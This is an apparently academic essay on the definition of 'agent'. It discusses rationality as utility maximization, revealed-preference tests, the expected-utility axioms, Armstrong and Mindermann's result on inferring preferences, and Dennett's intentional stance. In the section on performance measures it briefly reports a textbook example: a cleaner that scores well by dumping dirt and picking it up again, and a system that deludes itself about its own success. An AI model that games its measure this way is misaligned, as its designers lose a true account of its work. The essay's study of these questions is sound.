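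A definition can meet the demand for similarity without matching ordinary use in every clear case. Whales were once clear cases of fish in the ordinary sense, but biologists found it more useful not to count them as fish. By the same reasoning, the textbook definition isn't defective merely because it applies to clocks, which nobody ordinarily calls agents. But a departure from ordinary use has to be useful enough to justify it. A biologist who learns that whales are mammals, for example, can infer that they breathe air and suckle their young.

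A concept that seems to apply to everything may combine more than one idea, as Carnap's work on confirmation shows. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that the assumptions mixed two ideas. Evidence may make a hypothesis probable, or it may only make it more probable than before. If a test result raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10%, it supports the diagnosis in the second sense, but the diagnosis is still probably wrong. Some of Hempel's assumptions hold for one idea and some for the other, so the absurd conclusion no longer follows once the two ideas are separated. "Agent" may likewise need to be replaced by more than one exact concept.

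The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept doesn't solve a philosophical problem but changes the subject. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, so clearer problems should replace them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that on this approach no replacement is the correct one, only better or worse for a given purpose. Brun (2016) similarly describes explication as re-engineering concepts for the purposes of theory, and thinks that treating explications as definitions is a confusion. A critic who says that the textbook definition misses what agency really is makes much the same objection as Strawson. The objection is serious if the aim is to understand the ordinary notion, but not if it is to have a term for designing machines.

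### Prediction

A term can also be useful because it improves predictions. A jam on a motorway typically moves backwards at about 15 kilometres an hour, because cars leave it at the front while others join at the rear. An engineer who knows where the jam is now can predict that it will be about 2.5 kilometres further back in ten minutes. Someone who tracked the position and speed of each car could make the same prediction, but would need hundreds of measurements.

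How much a term improves prediction depends on the description it is compared with. If we already know that a row of cars is parked, calling it a "jam" doesn't help us predict that the cars will stay where they are. The improvement also depends on what the predictor knows and can compute. Someone with unlimited computing power who knew every car's position and speed would gain nothing from the word, whether the cars were parked or stuck in traffic.

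### The argument from breadth

Franklin and Graesser complained only that the textbook definition doesn't separate agents from programs. To conclude that it has no scientific content, a critic needs a longer argument:

1. The sensor-and-actuator definition applies to nearly everything.
2. A term that applies to nearly everything supports no generalization special to the things it applies to.
3. A scientific term must support generalizations of this kind.
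4. Therefore "agent", defined in this way, has no scientific content.

The first premise is true if "can be viewed as" is read strictly, but false if it is read loosely, so that "agent" applies only where the description is useful. The critic can then ask when the description is useful. The answer would have to mention something other than sensors and actuators, and that extra condition would give the term its scientific content.

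The second premise is false as it stands. Nearly everything people handle has mass, yet some physical laws hold only for things with mass. A body with mass can never reach the speed of light, while light, which has none, always travels at that speed in a vacuum. The term's breadth is an advantage here because it makes the law apply to so much.

The critic can still make a weaker claim, that "agent" in particular supports no such generalization. To answer this, a defender would have to name a property that every system with sensors and actuators has and at least some things without them lack, and it is hard to think of one. Every agent has an agent function, but this follows from the definitions alone, unlike the fact that copper conducts electricity.

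Quine points out that the negation of a projectible term need not be projectible. Ravens are a kind, but non-ravens include umbrellas and glaciers, so we learn almost nothing about the rest by examining some of them. Yet "non-male human" is projectible, because "human" already limits the group. A term too broad to support generalizations alone may still support them when combined with another condition.

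The third premise is also too strict, because it requires every scientific term to support generalizations of its own. In thermodynamics, a system is whatever part of the world a physicist decides to study, such as the gas in a cylinder. No law separates systems from other things, since any part of the world can be treated as a system. But physicists use the word to state the law that the total energy of an isolated system, one whose boundary neither matter nor energy crosses, stays the same. A more reasonable premise would require a scientific term either to support generalizations itself or to help scientists state them about narrower groups.

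### Wide terms in mathematics

Defenders of a wide definition have a good reply to this form of the requirement. Mathematicians prove a great deal using terms at least as wide as "agent", because their theorems concern subclasses. Franklin and Graesser defend their own broad definition with this comparison, using the topological space as their example. They tell readers not to worry about what the term means, but its meaning matters for judging whether the comparison works.

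A topological space is a set of points together with a choice of which subsets count as "open". The empty set and the whole set must be open, and combining any open sets, or taking the overlap of two of them, must give an open set. Roughly, the open sets record which points are close to each other. Any set becomes a topological space if we count all its subsets as open. We can therefore view a football team as a topological space, but this gives no information about the team.

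Mathematicians can prove more about a topological space when they add conditions. A space is Hausdorff if any two different points lie in open sets that don't overlap. It is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact space. Without the ends they do not, and the function f(x) = x then has no highest value, because it gets as close to 1 as we like but never reaches it.

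"Dynamical system" is just as broad. It means a set of possible states with a rule for how the state changes over time, so it covers pendulums, populations and the stone. The table below gives some theorems that hold for subclasses of these two terms.

| Wide term | Added condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Topological space | It is compact | Any continuous function that assigns a number to each point reaches a highest value |
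| Topological space | It is Hausdorff | No sequence of points approaches two different limits |
| Topological space | It is both compact and Hausdorff | Two closed sets (the complements of open sets) with no point in common lie in open sets with no point in common |
| Dynamical system | It has finitely many states, and the current state alone fixes the next one | It ends up repeating the same cycle forever |
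| Dynamical system | Its states are numbers, and each step brings any two of them closer by at least a fixed proportion | It has exactly one resting state and approaches it from every starting point |

To see how the last theorem works, suppose that a patient takes 100 milligrams of a drug every day and that the body removes half of what is present between doses. If x is the amount just after one dose, the amount just after the next is ½x + 100. If the amount starts at 100 milligrams, it goes to 150, 175 and 187.5. If it starts at 500 after an overdose, it goes to 350, 275 and 237.5. The gap between the two amounts halves every day, and both approach 200, which is the resting state because ½ × 200 + 100 = 200. A colony of bacteria that doubles every hour is also a dynamical system, but it doesn't meet the theorem's condition, and it keeps growing instead of approaching a resting state.

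Franklin and Graesser also write that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges, and that these concepts "succeed only because they are content free". This seems to undermine their comparison with topological spaces. If these spaces have no content, they look like a poor model for a definition that is supposed to have some.

The drug example resolves the conflict. The theorem would be true however drugs behaved, so it rules out no observation. But a blood test could refute the claim that the body removes half of this drug each day. If that claim is true, the theorem lets a doctor predict that the amount will settle at 200 milligrams. The scientific content comes from the claim that a real thing belongs to the subclass, and the wide term supplies the terms for defining it.

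The comparison therefore helps the textbook definition only if "agent" also has productive subclasses, about which we can make generalizations that depend on their members being agents. Red-hot agents burn whoever touches them, but so does anything else red-hot, so that generalization doesn't depend on their being agents. The theorem about compact spaces does depend on their being topological spaces, because compactness is a condition on open sets. A comparable result about agents would have to depend on what they perceive and do.

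Franklin and Graesser's own subclasses don't yet meet this standard. They list nine properties of agents, four of which every agent has by their definition. An agent may also be communicative, learning, mobile or flexible, or have a "character", in any combination, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible classes, such as mobile learning agents. Franklin and Graesser call such classes "potentially useful", but they state no generalization about any of them.

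They also sketch a classification, modeled on biology's, that first divides agents into biological, robotic and computational ones. They say that these "seem to be natural kinds", since even very young children distinguish living things, artifacts and abstract concepts. But this is evidence about how people sort things, which can be mistaken, as when people grouped whales with fish. It doesn't show that robotic agents share any further properties.

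### A tool that applies everywhere

Defenders can also reject the demand for generalizations. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analyzing systems, and a tool may be useful even if it applies to everything. Every place on Earth has a latitude, for example, and navigators still use latitudes to find their way.

This reply is sound, but it means that someone who defends "agent" as a universal tool can't also present a new program's being an agent as a discovery. Paris has a latitude, but so does every other place, so we learn something about Paris only when we are told that its latitude is about 49 degrees north. Similarly, we learn something about the program when we are told which percept sequences lead to which actions.

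A claim of usefulness also needs evidence. Navigators know that latitudes are useful because a ship that steers by the wrong latitude misses its harbour. For agents, the evidence might be that engineers who start with Russell and Norvig's four headings build better systems than engineers who start another way. Russell and Norvig show how to fill in the headings, but they don't compare the results with those of another method.

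### Too wide, or relative to an observer

The complaint that the definition applies to too much is separate from the complaint that its application depends on who is looking, though the two are easy to confuse. Whether a plant is a weed depends on the gardener, but most plants in most gardens are not weeds. Everything in a garden is a physical object, no matter who is looking.

A concept can depend on an observer and still have scientific content if people state which observer they mean and know how the description changes for a different one. Motion is an example. Any object can be viewed as moving, because some possible observer is moving past it, so "can be viewed as moving" is uninformative. "Moving relative to the road" is informative because it is false of some objects, such as parked cars. Physicists also know how to convert one observer's description into another's. At everyday speeds,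 for example, a passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 moves at 105 relative to the track.

Defining an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving and acting" is too wide even after the observer has made every choice the definition leaves open. A stone still counts as an agent once someone has chosen its surface as the boundary and the air temperature as its percept. "Can be viewed as moving" also depends on the observer's choices, but fixing them helps much more, because parked cars no longer count as moving once the road is the point of reference.

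Franklin and Graesser's camera robot is not an agent in the dark, and whether it is dark doesn't depend on who describes the robot.

Neither kind of definition has yet been tested for scientific content. A defender of the wide definition needs a condition on percepts and actions that has consequences it doesn't already state. A narrower definition must do more than exclude the stone and the payroll program, since a list of approved examples could do that. The systems it admits must also share properties that nobody used to select them. Suppose a definition admits thermostats and bacteria. If the way thermostats behave when a sensor fails gave biologists good reason to expect something similar of bacteria, that would be evidence that the definition had picked out a real group.

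## Rational agents, and why maximizing something excludes nothing

One way to narrow the textbook definition is to reserve "agent" for systems that act rationally. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings consider a proposal that an agent must be autonomous, meaning it operates without direct intervention or guidance, and rational, meaning it maximizes its performance according to some "valuation function". They call this "a weak criterion for agenthood" because a transistor meets it.

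A transistor used as a switch passes current when the voltage at its control terminal is high enough and blocks it otherwise, with nobody guiding it from moment to moment. If the valuation function awards a point for every moment the transistor behaves this way, a working transistor earns every point. Wooldridge and Jennings don't write out such a function, but anyone can, because the criterion requires only "some" function and doesn't restrict which.

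Wooldridge and Jennings also discuss a stricter usage, from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, that reserves the word "agent" for "high-level" systems that work with symbols and perhaps reason logically. This excludes transistors and thermostats, but they reject it because it also excludes Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed impressive tasks without any explicit reasoning.

### A measure for every agent function

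Every agent function maximizes some measure, however complicated or foolish the behaviour, so the transistor's simplicity is not what lets it pass. The proof takes a few lines.

Let a history be a full record of what a system perceives and does over n steps:

h = p₁, a₁, p₂, a₂, …, pₙ, aₙ

Each p is a percept and each a is the action that follows it. Take any agent function f. A history agrees with f if every action in it is the one that f assigns to the percepts up to that point, so that aₖ = f(p₁, …, pₖ) at each step k. Now define a utility function U:

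U(h) = 1 if h agrees with f

U(h) = 0 if it doesn't

A system that follows f produces only histories that agree with f, whatever its environment does, so it always scores 1. No history scores more than 1, so no other system can have a higher expected score, and f is therefore optimal for U.

The proof needs no assumptions about the environment, which may be random or hostile. It also shows that f is the only optimal behaviour, in the sense that any system with some chance of departing from f has an expected score below 1. If f is random, we can give a score of 1 to every history that f might produce. Then f is still optimal, but so is any system that takes only actions f might take.

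The score does have to cover the whole history. Suppose a system instead earned a point for each step at which it matched f, and f sometimes ended the run early by switching the machine off. A system that departed from f once, stayed on and matched f from then on would earn more points than one that always matched f.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a construction of this kind to make a hopeful point about training machines. Let H be the set of histories in which a machine behaves as its users intend. If H has any members, a reward function can produce this behaviour by giving a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to H. The paper then discusses whether anyone could learn that function from a reasonable amount of data. It is reassuring for an engineer that a suitable function exists whatever the users want, but this is a problem for anyone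 who wants to define agents, because H could be any nonempty set of histories.

The table compares the textbook's simple vacuum cleaner with the one that shuttles between its two squares and never sucks. It covers three steps, and both machines start in square A with both squares dirty.

| Step | The cleaner that never sucks | The simple cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, dirty: moves right | A, dirty: sucks |
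| 2 | B, dirty: moves left | A, clean: moves right |
| 3 | A, dirty: moves right | B, dirty: sucks |
| Score for agreeing with the function that never sucks | 1 | 0 |
| Score of one point per clean square after each step | 0 | 4 |

The machine that never cleans is perfectly rational by one measure and could not do worse by the other.

Russell and Norvig might object that U isn't a performance measure in their sense, because they require a measure to score the states of the environment and U scores actions. The requirement makes no difference in this example, because the state of the two-square world includes the cleaner's position. We can give a score of 1 to the sequence of states in which both squares stay dirty and the cleaner changes square at every step. The requirement matters only for actions that don't change the state. A cleaner in square A that tries to move left hits the wall and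 stays where it is, so no score on states could rank that above doing nothing.

They also advise designers to choose a measure "according to what one actually wants in the environment" rather than how they think the machine should behave. U goes against this advice, but the advice isn't part of the definition of a rational agent. People can also want odd things. For example, a detective who wants the dust in a room left alone has a use for a cleaner that never sucks.

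Saying that a system maximizes some utility function rules out no behaviour, whereas saying that it maximizes the number of clean squares rules out a great deal. AI Impacts draws the same conclusion in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* about arguments that advanced systems will become coherent, meaning that their choices will fit a single utility function. Any history of behaviour is coherent, because some utility function ranks that history above all others.

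This problem also affects attempts to measure how strongly a system pursues goals. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) observe that every system with a fixed rule for choosing actions is as goal-directed as possible with respect to those actions, if the class of utility functions is rich enough. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. As remedies, they describe leaving the system's own actions out of what the utility function can score, or penalizing complicated utility functions. These remedies make it harder to credit a system with a goal for every quirk in its behaviour, but neither excludes the cleaner that never sucks, since "keep the floor dirty" is a simple function of the state of the floor.

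A more definite restriction, common in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from rewards, is that the reward be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a guard robot should inspect the left and right corridors at a junction in turn, returning to the junction each time. If alternating is optimal, the two corridors must give the same reward, so going left every time is just as good, and no Markov reward can make alternating better. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gives an efficient procedure for checking whether a particular task is one of them. But whether a Markov reward can express a task depends on how we describe the state. If the robot's state includes which corridor it visited last, a Markov reward for alternating is easy to write.

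### What a shopper's choices can refute

Economists faced the same problem when they asked whether consumers maximize utility. An observer can see what people buy and at what prices, but not their utility functions. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without further conditions no purchases could count against the hypothesis. A constant utility function gives every bundle of goods the same utility, so any purchase maximizes it.

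The hypothesis becomes testable once we add that the buyer always prefers more to less. Suppose that there are two goods, apples and pears, and write (1, 2) for one apple and two pears. We observe two purchases:

| Prices of an apple and a pear | What the buyer takes | What it costs | What the other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) would have cost 4 |
| 2 and 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | (1, 2) would have cost 4 |

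In the first purchase, the buyer chose (1, 2) but could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining coin on a third apple. So (1, 2) must be at least as good as (3, 1), which is better than (2, 1) because it has one more apple. In the second purchase, the buyer chose (2, 1) but could have had (1, 3), so by the same reasoning (2, 1) must be better than (1, 2). No utility function that always favours having more can fit both choices.

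The generalized axiom of revealed preference extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. If a buyer buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, the choice reveals that x is at least as good as y to the buyer. If y would have cost strictly less, the choice reveals that x is better. The axiom forbids any chain of purchases in which each bundle is revealed to be at least as good as the next and the last is revealed to be better than the first.

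Anyone who maximizes a utility function that favours more must obey this axiom, since a forbidden chain would make a bundle better than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the much less obvious converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom, some continuous utility function that always favours more fits all of them. The hypothesis therefore implies nothing about such data beyond the axiom.

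The proof shows how to build the function. Each purchase t gets a number uₜ and a positive weight λₜ, and the utility of a bundle x is the smallest, over all the purchases, of

uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x at the prices of purchase t − amount spent in purchase t)

Suppose that a second buyer reacts to the same prices more sensibly, taking (2, 1) when apples are cheap and (1, 2) when pears are cheap, and spending 4 each time. Setting both u's to 0 and both weights to 1 gives the utility of a apples and b pears as

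U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 4

At the first prices, a + 2b − 4 is at most 0 for every bundle the buyer can afford with 4 coins, so none can have a utility above 0. The bundle (2, 1) has a utility of 0, so the buyer did as well as possible. The same check works for the second purchase.

No such numbers exist for the first buyer. The construction works only if each purchase's u is no greater than the value that the other purchase's expression gives to the bundle bought in that purchase, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible when both weights are positive.

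Some extra conditions don't make the hypothesis easier to refute. Afriat's function is also concave, which means that a mix of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities, as when each further apple adds less utility than the one before. But any purchases that fit a function under which a slight change can always make the buyer better off also fit a concave one. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) says that the hypotheses with and without concavity have "the same empirical content".

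Testing the hypothesis also requires data that could contradict it. If prices never change and the buyer has more to spend each month, no purchases can violate the axiom, because each month's bundle is revealed to be better than all the earlier, cheaper ones, and never the reverse. Even a buyer who spent the whole budget at random would pass. Dziewulski and colleagues also mention that a true utility maximizer can violate the axiom if shops sell goods only in whole units, because the money left over may be too little to buy anything.

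In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes testing language models with theorems like Afriat's, by asking a model to divide a budget among goods at many different prices. The tester only checks whether the model's choices are consistent with each other, and doesn't need to know the right answers. One way to grade the result is to shrink the budgets used to work out what the buyer could have afforded, until the contradiction disappears. Our first buyer passed over a bundle that cost 4 when spending 5, so the contradiction lasts until the budgets shrink to 4/5, which gives a grade of 0.8. A perfectly consistent buyer gets 1.

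Andrews reports that a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues gave budgets of this kind to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Its average grade was above 0.997 in choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than human subjects scored in comparable experiments. The tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so they may have missed inconsistencies that harder tests would find. The result is still a problem for defining agents by their consistency, because GPT-3.5 would then have been a clearer case of an agent than the people were. Andrews does not make this claim, and stresses that a model can be perfectly consistent in pursuing a terrible objective.

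### The expected-utility axioms, and how to escape them

Choices between gambles seem to offer a stricter test. A lottery, in this sense, gives each outcome a known probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Continuity forbids treating one outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. Independence requires that if someone prefers A to B, they also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both.

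The best-known violation of independence is due to the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take a million dollars for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people would take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of five million, one million and nothing. The first choice requires

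0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

and the second requires exactly the opposite. No utility function for money, however strange, fits both.

The statistician Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. His axioms, published in 1954, include the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two acts must not depend on circumstances in which both have the same result. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, we can describe that person as maximizing expected utility with their own probabilities.

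Savage's axioms cover every comparison a person could make, but Andrews describes a test by Echenique and Saito that needs only a finite number of choices. Suppose a stallholder can buy contracts that pay one pound if it rains on market day, and others that pay one pound if it stays dry. When rain contracts cost 60 pence and dry ones 30, she buys three rain and two dry. When both cost 45 pence, she buys two rain and seven dry. These purchases satisfy the generalized axiom, because the second bundle would have cost £3.30 at the first prices, more than the £2.40 she spent on the first bundle.

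Her choices still don't fit expected utility if each extra pound adds no more to her utility than the last. At the first prices, she refused to give up a small amount of rain money for twice as much dry money, even though she had less dry money, so she must think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. At the second prices, she refused to swap dry money for an equal amount of rain money, even though she now had less rain money, so she must think dry weather at least as likely as rain. Expected utility with a fixed forecast therefore excludes choices that ordinary utility maximization allows.

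All of these violations disappear if we describe the options in more detail. Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing may feel foolish in a way they would not after losing the longer gamble. If "nothing, after refusing a certain million" and plain "nothing" are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the two inequalities no longer conflict. The stallholder might value a pound more on a wet day than on a dry one, or have heard a new forecast. For the shopper, pears on Monday and pears on Tuesday can count as separate goods.

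We can reconcile cyclical preferences with maximization in the same way. If someone chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple, we can say that a cherry chosen over an apple is a different outcome from a cherry turned down for a banana. The three choices then involve six different outcomes, so they no longer form a cycle.

A common argument against such preferences is that a trader could exploit them. If the person will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana and a third to swap the banana for an apple, the trader gains three pence and the person ends up with an apple again. Andrews reports that researchers have found language models can be exploited in this way. But the trader's profit is a loss to the person only if they would rather have kept the pennies, and a utility function over whole histories could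 just as well assign higher utility to trading in circles. Like the argument about the shopper, this one works only if we assume that the buyer wants more of something.

That assumption is often reasonable. Animals that wasted food in this way would leave fewer descendants, and engineers who train a machine on its final results would tend to eliminate strategies that waste resources by going round in circles. So there is good reason to expect animals and trained machines to have preferences about something other than the shape of their own histories. But that reason comes from facts about how such systems come into existence, and we could not have derived it from the axioms alone.

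The axioms therefore have content only if an observer says in advance which differences between outcomes count. Even then, most of the axioms concern choices the observer may never see. Watching a system shows which history it produced, but not which lottery over histories it would have preferred. Andrews notes that the continuity axiom has no consequences for a finite set of options.

### Separating goals from planning

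So far we have assumed that a system chooses the best actions for its goals, and have asked which goals would fit its behaviour. But real people make mistakes. A man who never gets to the gym may want to be fit and plan badly, or he may not care about fitness. Could an observer who allowed for mistakes tell which is true?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine an agent's preferences. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce exactly the person's behaviour.

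Their first theorem is that every reward function can be paired with some planner so that the pair fits the observed behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. The cleaner that never sucks shows how different the fitting pairs can be.

| What the reward function favours | How the planner works |
|---|---|
| A dirty floor | It finds the best actions for the reward |
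| A clean floor | It finds the worst actions for the reward |
| Nothing, since everything scores zero | It ignores the reward and moves between the squares |
| Exactly the moves that the cleaner makes | It takes whichever action scores highest at once |

The last row is the construction from the proof that every agent function is optimal, except that it assigns a score to each action rather than to the whole history.

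Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help an observer choose between pairs. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Running a fitting pair's planner on its reward function generates the behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour can't be much longer than the shortest program for any fitting pair. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behaviour into one for the pair in the third or fourth row of the table. These pairs, which they call degenerate, are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite either.

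The number of instructions depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct pair for some person was a single symbol and all the others were enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which the basic steps of their construction are short, but they acknowledge that there is no settled account of what makes a language reasonable.

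They also conjecture that the pair most people would accept, with sensible goals and recognizable biases, is considerably more complicated than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favor the degenerate ones. They don't prove the conjecture, but they support it by noting that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked subjects about Allais's gambles in 1974, the subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

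The theorem rules out learning from behaviour alone where a person's goals stop and the planning begins, but it does not show that the person has no goals. The shortest program for the person's behaviour might itself contain a list of goals and a procedure for pursuing them. The third row's recipe would then relabel that whole program as a planner and attach an empty reward function to it, but the goals would still be in the program. Someone who could examine the mechanism would have more evidence. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a neural network might one day reveal what it is directed at, though they described such work in 2024 as in its infancy.

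Armstrong and Mindermann favour adding assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. They think people must already share some of these, since we constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree. A common assumption in machine learning is that people pick better actions more often than worse ones, with random errors. This fails when errors are systematic, because someone who makes the same mistake every day will seem to want the result. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions, combined with plenty of data, will do better.

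Varying an agent's environment provides evidence about its goal only if we assume something about how it plans. Suppose an engineer rewires the cleaner so that moving removes dust and sucking spreads it, and the cleaner continues to move. If we know the cleaner always chooses the best actions for its goal, this refutes the idea that its goal is a dirty floor, and with enough such changes we could learn almost everything about its goal. But if its planning may be faulty, we can say that the goal is still a dirty floor and that the planner does not account for the rewiring.

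A third approach is to assume that a system does the best it can with limited time, memory and computing power. Many apparent biases might then be sensible short cuts, which would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could work in theory but consider it extremely difficult in practice. When applied to people, it also assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they say is "certainly not the case". Resource limits exclude many agent functions, such as the complete lookup table for chess, but they don't remove the degenerate pairs. This is because any behaviour that a system can compute within its limits has degenerate pairs that need hardly any more resources.

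### A measure from outside and goals of the system's own

Russell and Norvig avoid this difficulty by letting a designer choose the performance measure, so nobody has to infer it from the machine's behaviour. Calling a cleaner rational then has definite content, but only about how well the machine serves a purpose someone else set.

That purpose need not appear anywhere in the machine, and may not even be what the designer wanted. Russell and Norvig describe a cleaner whose designer scores it by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A rational cleaner could raise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again. Russell and Norvig also refuse to let a system judge its own success, because it could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself that it had succeeded, much as people decide they never really wanted a prize they failed to win.

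A goal belongs to a system in a stronger sense if something inside the system represents the goal and helps to select its actions. Many chess programs contain a formula that scores positions and a search procedure that looks for moves leading to high scores. If a programmer reverses the formula, the same search will find moves that lose. We can therefore separate the goal from the planning by examining the program, which we could not do by watching its games. The cleaner that never sucks may contain no representation of a goal, and the measure it maximizes may exist only in our description of it. But the chess program's formula came from a programmer or a training process, so the program will not satisfy anyone who thinks an agent must be the source of its own goals.

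### The hard cases

All nine hard cases maximize some utility function, as the proof guarantees. Suppose we fix the measure beforehand as the one a maker, owner or user would naturally have in mind. The calculator displays correct sums, the light switch works when pressed, and the payroll program applies the pay rules to the hours it receives. The clock moves its hands at the right rate, and the thermostat does about as well as anything could with a single strip of metal to sense the room, so all five are rational in the textbook's sense.

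The stone has no maker, but if all it can do is give off heat according to the laws of physics, it does the best it can by every measure. A bacterium has no user either, but a biologist who judged it by how fast it reached food would probably find room for improvement. A chess program that overlooks a forced win is not rational, because it could have worked out the win from the moves it had received. People constantly fail the test, even in everyday tasks such as buying fruit. The less a system can perceive and do, the more easily it passes, so a definition that required rationality would admit a light switch more readily than a person.

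## Calling something an agent only where that helps prediction

We can find a utility function to fit any system, so the answer to whether we can describe something as an agent is always yes. We could instead ask whether the agent description is better than the alternatives. A person would then be an agent because it is hard to predict people without mentioning what they believe and want. A stone would not be an agent, because we can predict it more simply with physics.

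In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) drew the distinction behind this proposal. He called ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

He ascribes three beliefs to a thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that it should be OK. He admits that this has only modest benefit, because people understand thermostats well enough without it, but it helps a little with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed that it was cold. In fact, a controller had failed to stop the flow of hot water because a valve was stuck. Ascribing beliefs to the thermostat suggested where to look for the fault, although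 a plumber could have asked whether the thermostat was reading too low.

McCarthy expected ascribing beliefs to be more useful for complicated programs. Someone with a program's complete listing could predict its behavior by simulating it, but the simulation might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs might also allow general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.

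He prefers to attribute to a system the fewest beliefs that account for its behaviour, and says this leaves none for "stones that don't change and don't behave". But a stone outdoors does change, because it warms and cools. To conclude that it has none, we have to add that the cooling formula accounts for these changes without beliefs.

### The light switch

Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, says one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent. On this view, the switch transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. He objects that the view "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical description. He defines an agent as an entity whose state someone views as made up of beliefs, commitments and the like, and concludes that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer".

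Shoham requires three things before a programmer may call a component a belief: a precise theory of the mental term, a demonstration that the machine obeys the theory, and a demonstration that the theory helps in analysing or designing the machine. In his example, a processor in a computer network "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every possible state of the network in which the processor's own state would be the same. Suppose processor A sends B a message and has had no reply. A's state is the same whether the message arrived or got lost, so A doesn't know that B has it.

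Researchers used this definition to prove properties of the rules by which processors communicate. Shoham grants that they could have replaced every mention of knowledge with a statement about the processors' states, but those statements would have been complex and hard to follow. Mental vocabulary can therefore help people prove things about networks, but this definition of knowledge doesn't distinguish networks from simpler devices such as the thermostat. While the thermostat's circuit is closed, its strip must be below 21 degrees, so by this definition the thermostat knows that the strip is below 21 degrees.

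Wooldridge and Jennings build usefulness into their definition of an agent. They say that we can ascribe beliefs and desires to more or less anything, so they reserve the term for a system "whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance". They also say that an agent is a system most conveniently described in this way. That is a different standard, because convenience depends on who is describing the system, whereas the simplest description might be the same for everyone.

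"Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice" points out that even someone with a full technical description of a computer wouldn't use it to explain why a menu appears when somebody clicks on an icon. But most people wouldn't mention the computer's desires either. They would say that programmers made the icon work that way.

### Three ways to predict

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies of prediction. From the physical stance, we predict a system's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and predicting what it will do requires the physical stance.

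From the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given where it is and what it has been exposed to. We then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett says this works on people almost all the time, and to some extent on clams, chess computers and thermostats. An electrician once described lightning to him in this way, saying that it always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths.

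For Dennett, a true believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. Wooldridge and Jennings apply this idea about belief to agents.

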